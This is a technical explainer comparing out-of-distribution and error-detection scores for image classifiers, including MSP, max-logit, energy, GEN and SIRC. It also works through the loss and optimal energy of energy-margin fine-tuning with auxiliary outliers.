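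This could explain why energy improved FPR95 much more than AUROC on CIFAR-10. The FPR95 threshold depends on the 5% of familiar images with the lowest scores, which for MSP are the ambiguous ones. If their MSPs are low, the threshold has to be low too, and many unfamiliar images pass. The energy score allows a higher threshold. But most familiar images are not ambiguous, so the AUROC changes much less.

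In the thousand-class example, the unfamiliar image weakly resembles fifty classes. Each of their logits is smaller than the largest logit, but together they contribute more than twice as much as it does to the sum inside the energy score. The energy score therefore wrongly ranks the unfamiliar image as more familiar than the other image, while MSP and the largest logit both rank the two correctly. With K classes, the energy score can add up to log K to the largest logit, so there is more room for this error when a classifier has many classes.

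The max-logit score ranks the inputs correctly in both examples. Because of the identity that links the three scores, it can misrank a pair of inputs only if energy or MSP also does. Its AUROC may not be higher than theirs, but it is likely to fall between them. In the nine classifiers above and the three that Shijo and colleagues tested, it was never the worst of the three scores.

### Checking the explanation against the tables

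If this explanation is right, energy and the max-logit score should differ little when a network has few classes. Their AUROCs differ by at most 0.1 points on the two CIFAR-100 classifiers in Yang and colleagues' table. On the ImageNet classifiers, the gap is at most 0.3 points for the convolutional networks, but energy is 1.1 to 5.2 points worse than the max-logit score for the transformers. A thousand classes therefore make the error possible, but whether it occurs depends on the network.

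Kim and colleagues found that in several ImageNet classifiers, the largest logit makes up an average of about 94% to 98% of the energy score for familiar images and 88% to 93% for unfamiliar ones. These averages do not explain why energy performs worse relative to the max-logit score on Swin-B than on ResNet-50, because they are almost the same for both models (97.1% and 92.8% on Swin-B). Detection depends on which individual images have many moderately large logits, and an average can hide them.

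The features that reach the last layer may matter more. In ResNets, these features are averages of non-negative values, and their overall size can vary widely between images. A ViT applies layer normalisation just before the last layer, which subtracts the mean of an image's features, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a scale and shift that are the same for every image. Before the scale and shift, every image's feature vector has the same norm, √768 or about 28 for ViT-B/16.

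Layer normalisation scales up the weak features that an unfamiliar image might otherwise produce. The image's logits can still be small if its features point away from all the class weights, but the size of the features no longer helps to identify it as unfamiliar. Energy and the max-logit score would then lose much of their advantage over MSP. This mechanism is consistent with the results in the two tables, but neither paper tested it, and it cannot explain why the two ViT-B/16 results differ so much.

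Attacks on a classifier provide another check because they deliberately change the logits. TriScore applied ten standard attacks, which make small changes to an image so that the network misclassifies it, to ImageNet test images and measured how well each score separated the altered images from the originals. The altered images still show classes the network has learned, so they are not OOD by the usual label-based definition.

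Averaged over the attacks, MSP had an AUROC of 59.6% on ResNet-50 and energy had 54.6%. On RegNet, energy did better, with 70.3% against 61.4% for MSP. On the two transformers, both were between 58% and 60%. Some attacks pushed energy's AUROC below chance on ResNet-50. It was 44.3% for an attack that changes the image in many small steps, so the altered images usually had higher energy scores than the originals. An attack that drives up the logit of a wrong class also drives up the energy score, which depends mainly on the largest logit.

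### A better score from the same probabilities

Energy can beat MSP even if it does not track input density, because MSP uses only the largest of the K softmax probabilities. Comparing energy with a score that uses more of them is a better test of the density claim. TriScore includes one, GEN, which Kim and colleagues describe as a generalised entropy that captures small variations in the softmax probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. GEN is computed without the mean logit.

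| Network | MSP, AUROC | Energy score, AUROC | GEN, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 82.7% | 83.3% |
| RegNet | 87.1% | 92.1% | 92.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.8% | 70.7% | 83.8% |
| Swin-T | 81.5% | 77.3% | 85.0% |

These figures weight near-OOD and far-OOD images equally. GEN beat both energy and MSP on all four networks. Its lead over energy was less than a point on the convolutional networks, and 8 and 13 points on the transformers. If the mean logit held useful information about input density, energy should have had an advantage over GEN, which cannot use the mean logit. Such information may still exist, since energy may have used it badly, but these tests give no sign that it helped.

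### When confidence is the wrong signal

All of these scores measure how strongly an input matches the known classes. Li and colleagues argue that this is the wrong thing to measure for detection, because an input can match a known class strongly without belonging to it, and a familiar input can match several classes at once. Their paper gives evidence that both cause errors.

The tests covered 14 ImageNet classifiers, including ResNets, vision transformers and modern convolutional networks, with unfamiliar images from textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD. ImageNet-OOD contains images from a larger version of ImageNet, in classes that do not overlap with the thousand the networks had learned. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones (its FPR95). The averages for the max-logit score, energy and entropy were also above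 60%.

In their detailed results, the energy and entropy columns appear to have swapped labels, since the entropy figures follow the max-logit score more closely than the energy figures do. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between MSP and the max-logit score. On textures, the max-logit score did better than MSP on all 14 networks and cut the average FPR95 from 60% to 49%. On ImageNet-OOD, it did worse on all four ResNets, by 1 to 3 points. This matches TriScore's result for ResNet-50, where the gain came from far-OOD images.

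Larger networks with more varied training did better but still made many errors. The best results came from ViT-G/14, a very large transformer trained partly on internet-scale image data. Its FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was 56% with MSP and 45% with the max-logit score, compared with 77% and 80% for a ResNet-50.

Li and colleagues also measured MSP on 54 networks. Its AUROC rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%, above which the pretraining data mattered more. Networks pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet did much better on ImageNet-OOD than other networks of similar accuracy. But ImageNet-OOD consists of images from that larger version, so these networks had already trained on the kind of image that counts as unfamiliar in this test. Differences between architectures can therefore partly reflect differences in their pretraining data.

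Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet photographs that fit more than one class. These photographs are in-distribution, but their average uncertainty was higher than that of other in-distribution images on every logit-based score the team tried. The AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.

Energy should handle ambiguous photographs like the one in the table above well if the network gives them high logits, but that depends on how it combines the evidence for each class. Suppose that a photograph of a desk alone has a logit of 10 for "desk" and 0 for "lamp", and a photograph of a lamp alone has the reverse. If a photograph of both produces the average of their features, the last layer, which is linear, gives each class a logit of 5. The MSP is then about 0.5, and the energy score is about 5.7, compared with about 10 for either object alone. The energy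 score falls because averaging the features lowers the largest logit.

The second kind of error occurs when a network confidently assigns an unfamiliar input to one of its classes. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish automobiles from trucks, then showed it dogs. The network confidently labelled many dogs as trucks, and their MSPs overlapped entirely with those of real trucks.

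The same thing happened with a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 trained on all of ImageNet. Every logit-based score performed close to chance at separating the texture collection's "Striped" category from ImageNet photographs. Switching from MSP to energy does not fix such a case, because the network gives these textures large logits as well as confident predictions.

Li and colleagues conclude that simple methods such as MSP remain highly competitive and "tend to provide state-of-the-art results", even on more demanding benchmarks. In the newer tables, MSP is still competitive with the other simple scores but is no longer the best available. Averaged over the four networks in TriScore, its AUROC was 82.3%, compared with 82.8% for the max-logit score and 80.7% for energy. GEN reached 86.2%, and CADRef, which compares an input's features with class averages from the training data, reached 87.1%.

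### Information that the logits leave out

CADRef's result suggests that the features contain evidence about familiarity that the three simple scores miss. To test this directly, Yang and colleagues split each feature vector into a part along the predicted class's weights and a remainder at right angles to it. Familiar images of the same class tended to have remainders that pointed in similar directions. The researchers then scored each image by how closely its remainder matched the average direction for its predicted class.

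| Classifier | Energy score, AUROC | Remainder score, AUROC | Sum of both, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0% | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0% | 88.2% | 90.7% |

The remainder score beat energy on the three ImageNet networks and lost to it on the two CIFAR-100 networks. The sum of the two scores, after rescaling to a common scale, beat both on all five. Replacing energy with the max-logit score in the sum changed the average AUROC only from 84.9% to 84.8%, so the choice between energy and max-logit mattered far less than the information added by the remainder score.

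Yang and colleagues explain the gain by saying that logit-based scores depend only on the part of the features along the class weights. This is exact for the largest logit, apart from the constant that the last layer adds, but energy and MSP also use the other classes' logits, which depend on the rest of the features too. The results still show that the K logits together leave out useful evidence, since a network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes reduces each image's features to 1,000 numbers.

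Unlike the energy score, the remainder score needs examples of the training data. About 13 images per ImageNet class were enough, and using the full training set improved the AUROC by at most 0.8 points. The remainder score helped least when the unfamiliar images were very similar to the training classes. With CIFAR-10 images as the unfamiliar set for the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, the combined score had an AUROC of 77.4%, compared with 79.2% for the energy score alone.

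## Does the energy score show when an answer on a familiar input is wrong?

The energy score shows to some extent when an answer is wrong, but the maximum softmax probability (MSP) shows it better. On image classifiers, the energy score's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is lower than MSP's, often by several points. A system that has to detect both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs does best with a softmax score as its main signal and a second score, computed from the network's features, to detect unfamiliar inputs.

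### Two reasons to abstain

A classifier of bird species will always be wrong about a photograph of a bat, because none of its classes is correct. It can also be wrong about a familiar input, for example by labeling a distant crow a raven. Researchers call detecting this second kind of error misclassification detection, or failure prediction.

The best rules for the two tasks differ, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, explain. Suppose a wrong answer on a familiar input costs 1 and abstaining costs c. The system should then answer when the true probability of the most likely class is at least 1 − c, so with c = 0.1 it needs a probability of 0.9. To reject unfamiliar inputs, it should instead use the density ratio introduced earlier, this time with the familiar inputs on top, and accept x when

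p(x | in-distribution) / p(x | OOD) > (1 − π)/π

where π is the share of familiar inputs. If 90% of inputs are familiar, the ratio has to exceed 1/9. The class probabilities do not appear in this rule, and the densities do not appear in the rule for wrong answers.

### Coverage and risk

In selective prediction, a system answers some inputs and abstains on others. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold for answering raises coverage, and the risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at each level of coverage.

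Suppose a ten-class classifier labels five familiar images and gets one wrong.

| Image | Answer | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.99 | 6.01 |
| 2 | Wrong | 0.62 | 5.48 |
| 3 | Right | 0.97 | 5.03 |
| 4 | Right | 0.94 | 4.56 |
| 5 | Right | 0.90 | 4.10 |

Image 2 has two close logits, 5 and 4.5. MSP ranks it last but energy ranks it second, so the two scores produce different curves from the same answers.

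| Coverage | Risk with MSP | Risk with energy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 0% | 33% |
| 80% | 0% | 25% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better. It is 4% for MSP and 26% for energy. The lowest possible AURC here is 4%, because the classifier makes one mistake in five whichever score is used. Some papers therefore report the excess AURC, which subtracts this minimum to measure only the ranking.

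### Why energy suits this task less

If a classifier's probabilities are exactly right, the chance that its answer is wrong is 1 − MSP, and no other score, including energy, can rank right answers above wrong ones more accurately. Energy also varies for reasons unrelated to the chance of error. Inputs A and B from the first section had the same class probabilities, and so the same chance of error, but their energy scores were 3 points apart. The mean logit, which is supposed to help with unfamiliar inputs, gives no information about the label in this case. Energy also hardly falls when two classes are both likely, as image 2 shows.

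A real classifier's probabilities are not exactly right, so another score could in principle beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Zhu and colleagues tested this on three convolutional networks, training each three times on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Network and training data | MSP, AUROC | Max-logit score, AUROC | Energy score, AUROC | AURC, MSP → energy |
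|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 1.0% → 1.5% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 90.6% | 90.5% | 0.5% → 0.7% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 89.6% | 89.2% | 0.6% → 0.9% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 84.9% | 77.7% | 76.8% | 8.9% → 12.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 85.6% | 85.1% | 4.7% → 5.7% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 86.2% | 79.1% | 78.0% | 6.6% → 10.0% |

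Energy did worse than MSP in all six cases, by 3 to 8 points of AUROC. Summing over the classes explains little of this gap, because the max-logit score does no summing and trails MSP by almost as much. Most of the gap seems to come from ranking answers by the size of the largest logit instead of by its lead over the others.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the weakness to energy being a density-based rule. That explanation assumes energy follows the density of familiar inputs, which ordinary training does not ensure. The algebra of the logits explains the result without that assumption.

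### Evidence from a broader benchmark

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared scores from several research fields on six image collections, using convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They did not test energy, but they tested the max-logit score, which beat energy in all six of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, so the 2022 results are indirect evidence about energy.

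With the convolutional networks and familiar images, the max-logit score had a worse AURC than MSP on five of the six collections. On animal photographs from camera traps, the AURC was 9.0% with max-logit and 6.2% with MSP, and on CIFAR-100 it was 8.8% and 7.0%. The two scores tied on CAMELYON, a collection of tissue images with two classes, tumour and no tumour. A tie is expected with two classes if the logits have a constant sum.

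The max-logit score also did worse than MSP when the classes stayed the same but the images changed. On CIFAR-100 images with noise, blur and similar corruptions, its AURC was 31.2%, against 28.9% for MSP. It did better than MSP mainly when the new images showed new classes, and even then the gain was usually small, such as 22.1% against 22.6% for a CIFAR-10 network that also received CIFAR-100 images. None of the methods that Jaeger and colleagues took from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of tests.

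They also measured the damage that MSP suffers when it rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. On the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the scores and cut the AUROC for wrong answers from 94.9% to 85.9%. A comparison that overlooks the problem will flatter energy, which does not round in this way. Jaeger and colleagues recommend 64-bit arithmetic. Another remedy is to compute

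f_max(x) − log Σ_{j≠max} exp(f_j(x))

which equals log(MSP/(1 − MSP)). It ranks inputs exactly as MSP does and keeps growing where MSP stops at 1.

More recent work has not replaced MSP for detecting errors on familiar images. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether a classifier's answer is more trustworthy if it stays the same after small rotations, blurring and similar changes to the image. On unaltered images, this check detected errors less well than MSP in every family of models. On one group of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. They recommend MSP, or the gap between the two largest logits, for this task. The check did help against deliberate attacks, separating attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for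 MSP.

### How accepting mistakes can improve a detection result

The usual OOD test counts every familiar image as one to accept, including those the classifier gets wrong, so a score can improve its result by ranking mistakes higher. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that energy does this. They trained a ResNet-50 five times on 200 ImageNet classes and used wildlife photographs from iNaturalist as unfamiliar inputs. Energy beat MSP in the usual test, but its advantage came from scoring wrong answers more like right ones. When they kept only the familiar images that the network had classified correctly, the AUROC was 94.1% for energy and 94.2% for MSP.

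Over all nine sets of unfamiliar images, energy was slightly better than the comparison score at separating them from correctly classified images, 92.1% to 91.0%. On familiar images that were classified wrongly, energy was worse by a much larger margin, 82.1% to 90.4%.

These figures give a rough idea of when energy would be the better single score. If a system should reject both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs, its AUROC is the average of the two AUROCs, weighted by how many inputs of each kind it receives. On this ResNet-50, energy beats MSP only if wrong answers on familiar inputs make up less than about 11% of the inputs to reject. The network gets 19% of familiar images wrong, so more than about 60% of all its inputs would have to be unfamiliar.

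The same calculation with FPR95 puts the crossover at about 30%. Both figures are for an even mixture of the nine unfamiliar sets, with the two kinds of error weighted equally. Xia and Bouganis varied the mixture and the weights. Energy was often worse than MSP over most settings. It beat MSP on plainly different images, such as textures and noise, when unfamiliar inputs were common, but never on images close to the training classes.

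### Combining two scores

Since MSP handles wrong answers well, Xia and Bouganis kept it and added a second score, S_2, that reacts only to unfamiliarity. Their method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), computes

C = −(S_1^max − S_1) · (1 + exp(−b(S_2 − a)))

Here S_1 is MSP or the negative entropy of the softmax output, and S_1^max is its largest possible value, which is 1 for MSP. The parameter a is three standard deviations below the average of S_2 on familiar data, and b is one divided by that standard deviation. Setting a and b doesn't require unfamiliar examples.

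An input with an MSP of 0.99 is 0.01 below the maximum. If its S_2 is average, the second factor is 1.05 and C is −0.0105, so MSP almost entirely determines the score. The factor rises to 2 when S_2 is three standard deviations below average and to 21 when it is six below. In the last case, the input scores about as low as one with an MSP of 0.80 and an average S_2. If MSP rounds to exactly 1, C is zero whatever S_2 is, so C needs the same care with rounding as MSP.

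The choices tested for S_2 were the overall size of the features and the "residual", which is minus the length of the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training features. The table gives results for the ResNet-50 when the threshold accepts 95% of correctly classified familiar images. ViM is an older detector that adds a weighted residual to the energy score.

| Score | Wrong familiar answers accepted | Unfamiliar images accepted |
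|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Negative entropy | 54.1% | 38.2% |
| Energy score | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM (energy and residual) | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 52.1% | 35.0% |
| SIRC (negative entropy and residual) | 54.0% | 30.1% |

SIRC using MSP and the residual matched energy on unfamiliar images and accepted no more wrong answers than MSP did. Most of the gain came from random-noise images, where the share accepted fell from 56.8% to 11.0%, and textures, where it fell from 36.6% to 19.8%. The share stayed at about 60% for unfamiliar ImageNet classes similar to the training classes.

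How the scores are combined matters as well as which scores are used. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual did worse than chance. ViM, which simply adds the residual to the energy score, accepted 44.6% of the frames, compared with 14.2% for energy alone. SIRC with negative entropy accepted 18.1%, close to the 17.6% for negative entropy alone, because a high S_2 leaves the softmax score almost unchanged.

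A system can also keep the two scores separate and accept an input only if each score passes its own threshold. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) propose measures for such systems in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. As one possible pairing, they give energy for detecting unfamiliar inputs and MSP for detecting wrong answers. One of their measures is the best balance a system can reach between the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly classified, and the share of all familiar inputs that it accepts and classifies correctly. Two thresholds can never do worse than one on this measure, because either threshold can be set low enough to pass every input.

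This guarantee depends on choosing the thresholds using the unfamiliar test images, which a developer usually cannot do. If each threshold separately accepts 95% of correct answers on familiar inputs, the two together may accept as few as 90%. On the OpenOOD benchmark, adding an OOD score to MSP helped clearly with far-OOD images but only marginally with near-OOD ones, consistent with SIRC's results.

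### Which score to use for both tasks

When all inputs are familiar, maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the best supported score. If unfamiliar inputs also occur, the evidence favours combining a softmax score with a feature-based one, and SIRC is the most directly tested way to do this. That evidence comes from convolutional networks, and it gives little reason to expect the combination to help with unfamiliar classes that resemble the training classes. Energy alone makes sense only where wrong answers on familiar inputs matter little, or where unfamiliar inputs are very common and clearly different from familiar ones.

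A second score can also help when familiar classes appear in unusual forms. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, combine MSP with a measure of how far an image's residual lies from those of training images in its predicted class. They convert both scores to percentiles, s_m for MSP and s_r for the residual measure, on correctly classified validation images. The combined score is

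w · ln s_m + (1 − w) · ln s_r

with the weight w chosen on ordinary validation images. Across five networks and 385 tests with corrupted or unusual images of familiar classes, the combination matched or improved on MSP's excess AURC in 382.

The gains were largest for models whose MSP performed worst. Of two versions of the same transformer, ViT-B/16, the one with the poorer MSP gained 0.42 percentage points of AUROC and the other gained 0.08. The tests did not include new classes, so they support using the method to detect wrong answers but do not show how well it would reject inputs from a new class, such as a bat given to a bird classifier.

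## How does energy-margin fine-tuning work, and what does the tuned energy estimate?

Energy-margin fine-tuning continues training a finished classifier with an extra loss. The loss lowers the free energy of the training data and raises that of auxiliary outliers, which are OOD examples used in this fine-tuning and kept separate from the OOD test examples. If this training reached its optimum, the free energy E(x) would depend only on how likely x is to have come from the training data rather than the auxiliary outliers. The tuned energy therefore estimates the ratio of the two densities, not the density of the training data.

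### The loss

Training on outliers is older than the energy score. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, kept the usual cross-entropy on training images and added a second loss on outliers, which pushes the softmax output towards the uniform distribution. Liu and colleagues kept this arrangement but put the second loss on the free energy instead. Their full objective is

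mean_in[−log p(y | x)] + λ · ( mean_in[max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + mean_out[max(0, m_out − E(x))²] )

where mean_in is an average over training data, mean_out is an average over auxiliary outliers, and λ is a weight. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second penalises a training image whose free energy lies above the margin m_in, and the third penalises an outlier whose free energy lies below the margin m_out, which is the higher of the two. Both penalties are squared hinges: they are zero on the correct side of the margin and grow with the square of the distance on the other side. Without margins, the network could reduce the loss forever by pushing the two groups of energies further apart.

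### One training step

Each step of the fine-tuning goes as follows:

1. Draw 128 labelled training images and 256 auxiliary outliers, and compute the logits and free energy of each.
2. Compute the cross-entropy on the training images. The outliers have no labels and don't enter this term.
3. Compute the squared hinge for every image, using m_in for training images and m_out for outliers.
4. Average each term over its own group, add them up with the weight λ, and update the network.

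For CIFAR-10, the margins are −23 for training images and −5 for outliers, with λ = 0.1. If a training image has a free energy of −11 and an outlier has one of −7, close to the values in Liu and colleagues' illustration, the training image's hinge term is (−11 + 23)² = 144, which adds 14.4 to the loss. The outlier's is (−5 + 7)² = 4, which adds 0.4. The training image dominates the loss at first because its energy is much further from its margin.

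Raising the logit f_k by a small amount lowers E by p_k times that amount. The gradient of the training image's penalty with respect to f_k is therefore −2λ(E − m_in)p_k, or −2.4p_k, and the gradient of the outlier's penalty is 2λ(m_out − E)p_k, or 0.4p_k. Ignoring the averaging over the batch, a step of size η on the logits raises the training image's logits by 2.4η in total and lowers the outlier's by 0.4η. The margin terms therefore change the mean logit, which plain cross-entropy steps do not, so the mean logit can come to reflect how familiar an input is.

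However, a single step on the energy penalty raises the largest logit most, whether or not its class is correct. Suppose a training image with a free energy of −11 has class probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second class is correct. A cross-entropy step alone would close the gap between the first two logits by 1.5η. With the energy penalty added, the first logit rises by 0.98η and the second by 1.28η, so the gap closes by only 0.3η. The two losses can therefore conflict during training, even though they agree at the optimum.

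### The original recipe

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned WideResNets they had already trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They set the loss weight λ to 0.1 and trained for 10 epochs, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 along a cosine curve. They took the number of epochs and the source of outliers from Hendrycks and colleagues, who had used a weight of 0.5 for their own loss on images.

The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, excluding any that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. Each epoch has 391 steps and uses 50,000 training images and about 100,000 outliers. Fine-tuning took about six minutes on one GPU.

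The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive images, so anyone repeating the method needs a substitute. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich's code repository *outlier exposure* offers a cleaned subset of 300,000 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues instead used OpenImages, about 8.9 million photographs, which they shrank to the size of CIFAR images. The choice of substitute matters because the outliers determine what the tuned energy estimates.

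### Choosing the margins

Liu and colleagues picked the margins that gave the lowest FPR95 on validation outliers. The best m_in was −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, and the best m_out was −5 for both. These values come from their appendix. The main text swaps the search ranges, listing −3, −5 and −7 for m_in and −15, −19, −23 and −27 for m_out.

The order of the margins matters because, with m_in = −5 and m_out = −23, any energy between −23 and −5 would satisfy both hinges, so a training image and an outlier could have the same energy without adding to the loss. *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Choi, Jeong and Choi, 2023) reused the loss with the margins in the appendix's order. The −27 margin for CIFAR-100 is the lowest value in the search range, so a lower one might have done better.

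Margins do not carry over between networks, because their logits differ in typical size. Liu and colleagues suggest searching around the network's average energies for familiar and unfamiliar inputs before fine-tuning. For a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, Choi and colleagues used margins of −12 and −6. An open-source implementation, pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.energy*, sets both margins to −1 and the weight to 1 by default, all of which differ from the original recipe. Its branch for pixel-labelling networks subtracts the logits from m_out where the formula subtracts the energy, so it pushes down an outlier's smallest logits instead of its largest.

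### Why two margins and not one

A simpler loss would need only one margin m, on the difference between the two energies:

max(0, E(x_in) − E(x_out) + m)

Liu and colleagues tried a single hinge loss on the difference between the energies of in-distribution and outlier inputs. They found that this difference could be stable while the energies themselves did not settle, and that training was more stable with two separate hinges.

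A possible reason is that nothing in this loss fixes the overall energy level, so the level can drift from step to step. Adding the same number to every logit of every input shifts all energies equally and changes neither the energy difference nor the cross-entropy. With m = 18, energies of −23 and −5 give zero loss, but so do −123 and −105. Two margins fix the level as well as the gap.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already used a margin on the difference between the log probabilities of a training example and an outlier, in generative models trained without labels. The drift can't happen in those models if their densities are properly normalised, because densities that integrate to 1 cannot all rise by the same factor. It can happen in a classifier because its energies have no such constraint.

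### The optimal energy

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out the energy that minimises the expected loss. Let q(x) be the probability that x came from the training data, if we draw half of all inputs from the training data and half from the auxiliary outliers:

q(x) = p(x | in) / (p(x | in) + p(x | out))

The mixture is half and half because the objective averages over each group separately, so the larger outlier batches do not change it. At a given input, the expected energy penalty is proportional to

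q · max(0, E − m_in)² + (1 − q) · max(0, m_out − E)²

If E is below m_in, only the second term is positive, and raising E reduces it. If E is above m_out, only the first term is positive, and lowering E reduces it. The minimum therefore lies between the margins. Setting the derivative to zero there gives q(E − m_in) = (1 − q)(m_out − E), and so

E*(x) = q(x) · m_in + (1 − q(x)) · m_out

The optimal energy is a weighted average of the two margins. The next table gives its values for the CIFAR-10 margins.

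| q(x) | Ratio p(x given in) / p(x given out) | Optimal free energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | −22.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −21.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −14.0 |
| 0.1 | 1/9 | −6.8 |

E* falls as q rises, and q rises with the density ratio. The tuned energy score therefore ranks inputs in the same order as the ideal two-way classifier between training data and auxiliary outliers. The ranking is the same for any two margins with m_in below m_out.

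The ratio can rank inputs differently from the training density. Suppose that one kind of picture makes up 0.1% of the training data and 0.001% of the outliers, while another makes up 10% of both. The second kind is a hundred times more common in the training data, but its optimal energy is −14, while the first kind's is −22.8. The first kind scores as more familiar because it is so rare among the outliers. The earlier objection about coordinates doesn't apply to the tuned energy, because a ratio of densities doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

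When 90% of inputs are familiar, the earlier rule for rejecting unfamiliar ones sets the cut-off at a ratio of 1/9. If the energy is perfectly tuned, this means accepting inputs with a free energy below −6.8. The rule is right only if the unfamiliar inputs encountered in deployment follow the same distribution as the auxiliary outliers.

Near the margins, large differences in the ratio produce only small differences in the energy. When q goes from 0.99 to 0.999, the ratio grows tenfold but the energy changes by only 0.16. This doesn't affect the ideal ranking, but in a real network, small errors in the energy could easily outweigh such a difference.

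### Why the class probabilities can stay the same

At the optimum, the classifier does not have to give up accuracy to satisfy the margins. If the logits that minimise cross-entropy at x have free energy E♯(x), adding E♯(x) − E*(x) to each of the K logits changes the free energy to E*(x). As shown earlier, such a shift leaves every class probability and the cross-entropy unchanged, so the shifted logits minimise both losses.

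Input A from the first section, with logits of 5, 2 and 1, has an MSP of 0.936 and a free energy of −5.07. If q = 0.9, the optimal energy is −21.2, so we add 16.13 to each logit and get 21.13, 18.13 and 17.13. If q = 0.1, we add 1.73 and get 6.73, 3.73 and 2.73. The MSP stays at 0.936 because every logit shifts by the same amount. Cross-entropy determines the differences between the logits but doesn't depend on this shift, which the margin terms determine. Grathwohl and colleagues used the shift to represent a density, whereas here it represents a density ratio.

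The value of λ does not matter either, as long as it is positive, because the two losses don't compete at the optimum. In practice, the settings do matter. Liu and colleagues report that setting m_in too low makes optimisation difficult and detection worse. The theorem cannot explain this effect, which suggests that the fine-tuned network has not reached the optimum.

### What the theorem assumes

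The result applies to a network that can compute any function and has unlimited data. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that convergence to this optimum "can be infinitely slow" and that each training method has its own biases. Fine-tuning lasts only ten epochs, which is far from these ideal conditions.

Unlimited data matters as much as unlimited capacity. In a finite training set, no image appears both as a training example and as an outlier, so a network flexible enough to memorise the set could put every training image below m_in and every outlier above m_out. The penalty would then be zero, and the loss would not constrain the energy of any other image. With finite data, the intermediate energies in the table arise only if the network is smooth enough to give similar images similar energies, and how it does this depends on the network, not the loss.

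The theorem also assumes that the outliers could take any value an input can take. If neither the training data nor the outliers include anything like x, q(x) is undefined and any energy at x is optimal. Photographs from the web are varied, but they include few handwritten digits or images from a faulty camera. Li and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they used Outlier Exposure to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with auxiliary images from TIN-597. The model became better at detecting most sets of images with new classes, but not handwritten digits, which they suggest differ too much from natural images.

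Training on outliers that are too easy to recognise does little to improve detection. Hendrycks and colleagues tried images distorted with noise, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD inputs no better than before. Outliers that overlap with the training classes raise the optimal energy for inputs from those classes. A web collection may still contain other pictures of cats after the CIFAR-10 images are removed. If cats make up 10% of the training data and 1% of the outliers, q is about 0.91 for a typical cat, and the optimal energy is −21.4 instead of −23. The cleaned subset avoids most of this overlap by leaving out images that belong to CIFAR classes.

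### Other losses on the energy

Choi and colleagues changed the loss because outliers do not spread evenly over the classes. A classifier might label far more of them "bird" than "truck". They compute a number Z for each outlier, the average of the classes' shares among the outliers, weighted by the classifier's probabilities for that image. They then raise the outlier's margin to m_out + αZ and multiply its penalty by Z, so outliers in the popular classes face a stronger push. (The paper prints the energy and the margin in the opposite order, but its account of the effect fits this one.)

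This changes what the energy estimates. If we treat Z as fixed, the optimum is

E = (q · m_in + (1 − q) · Z · (m_out + αZ)) / (q + (1 − q) · Z)

For CIFAR-10, Choi and colleagues set α to 10. An input with q = 0.5 then has an optimal energy of −21.3 if Z = 0.1 and −18.2 if Z = 0.3. Two inputs with the same density ratio no longer get the same energy, because energy now also rises with an input's resemblance to the classes that attract outliers.

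*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes an approach without margins, which comes from an earlier method, VOS. A learned function φ turns the free energy into a single logit, which is trained with binary cross-entropy to tell training data from outliers. The optimum is φ(E) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds. If φ is linear, the energy changes linearly with the log of the density ratio and does not flatten out near a margin. VOS also generates its outliers, for instance by sampling from the tails of Gaussians fitted to each class's features. The ratio then compares the training features with those tails rather than with web photographs.

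### Outlier Exposure and a background class

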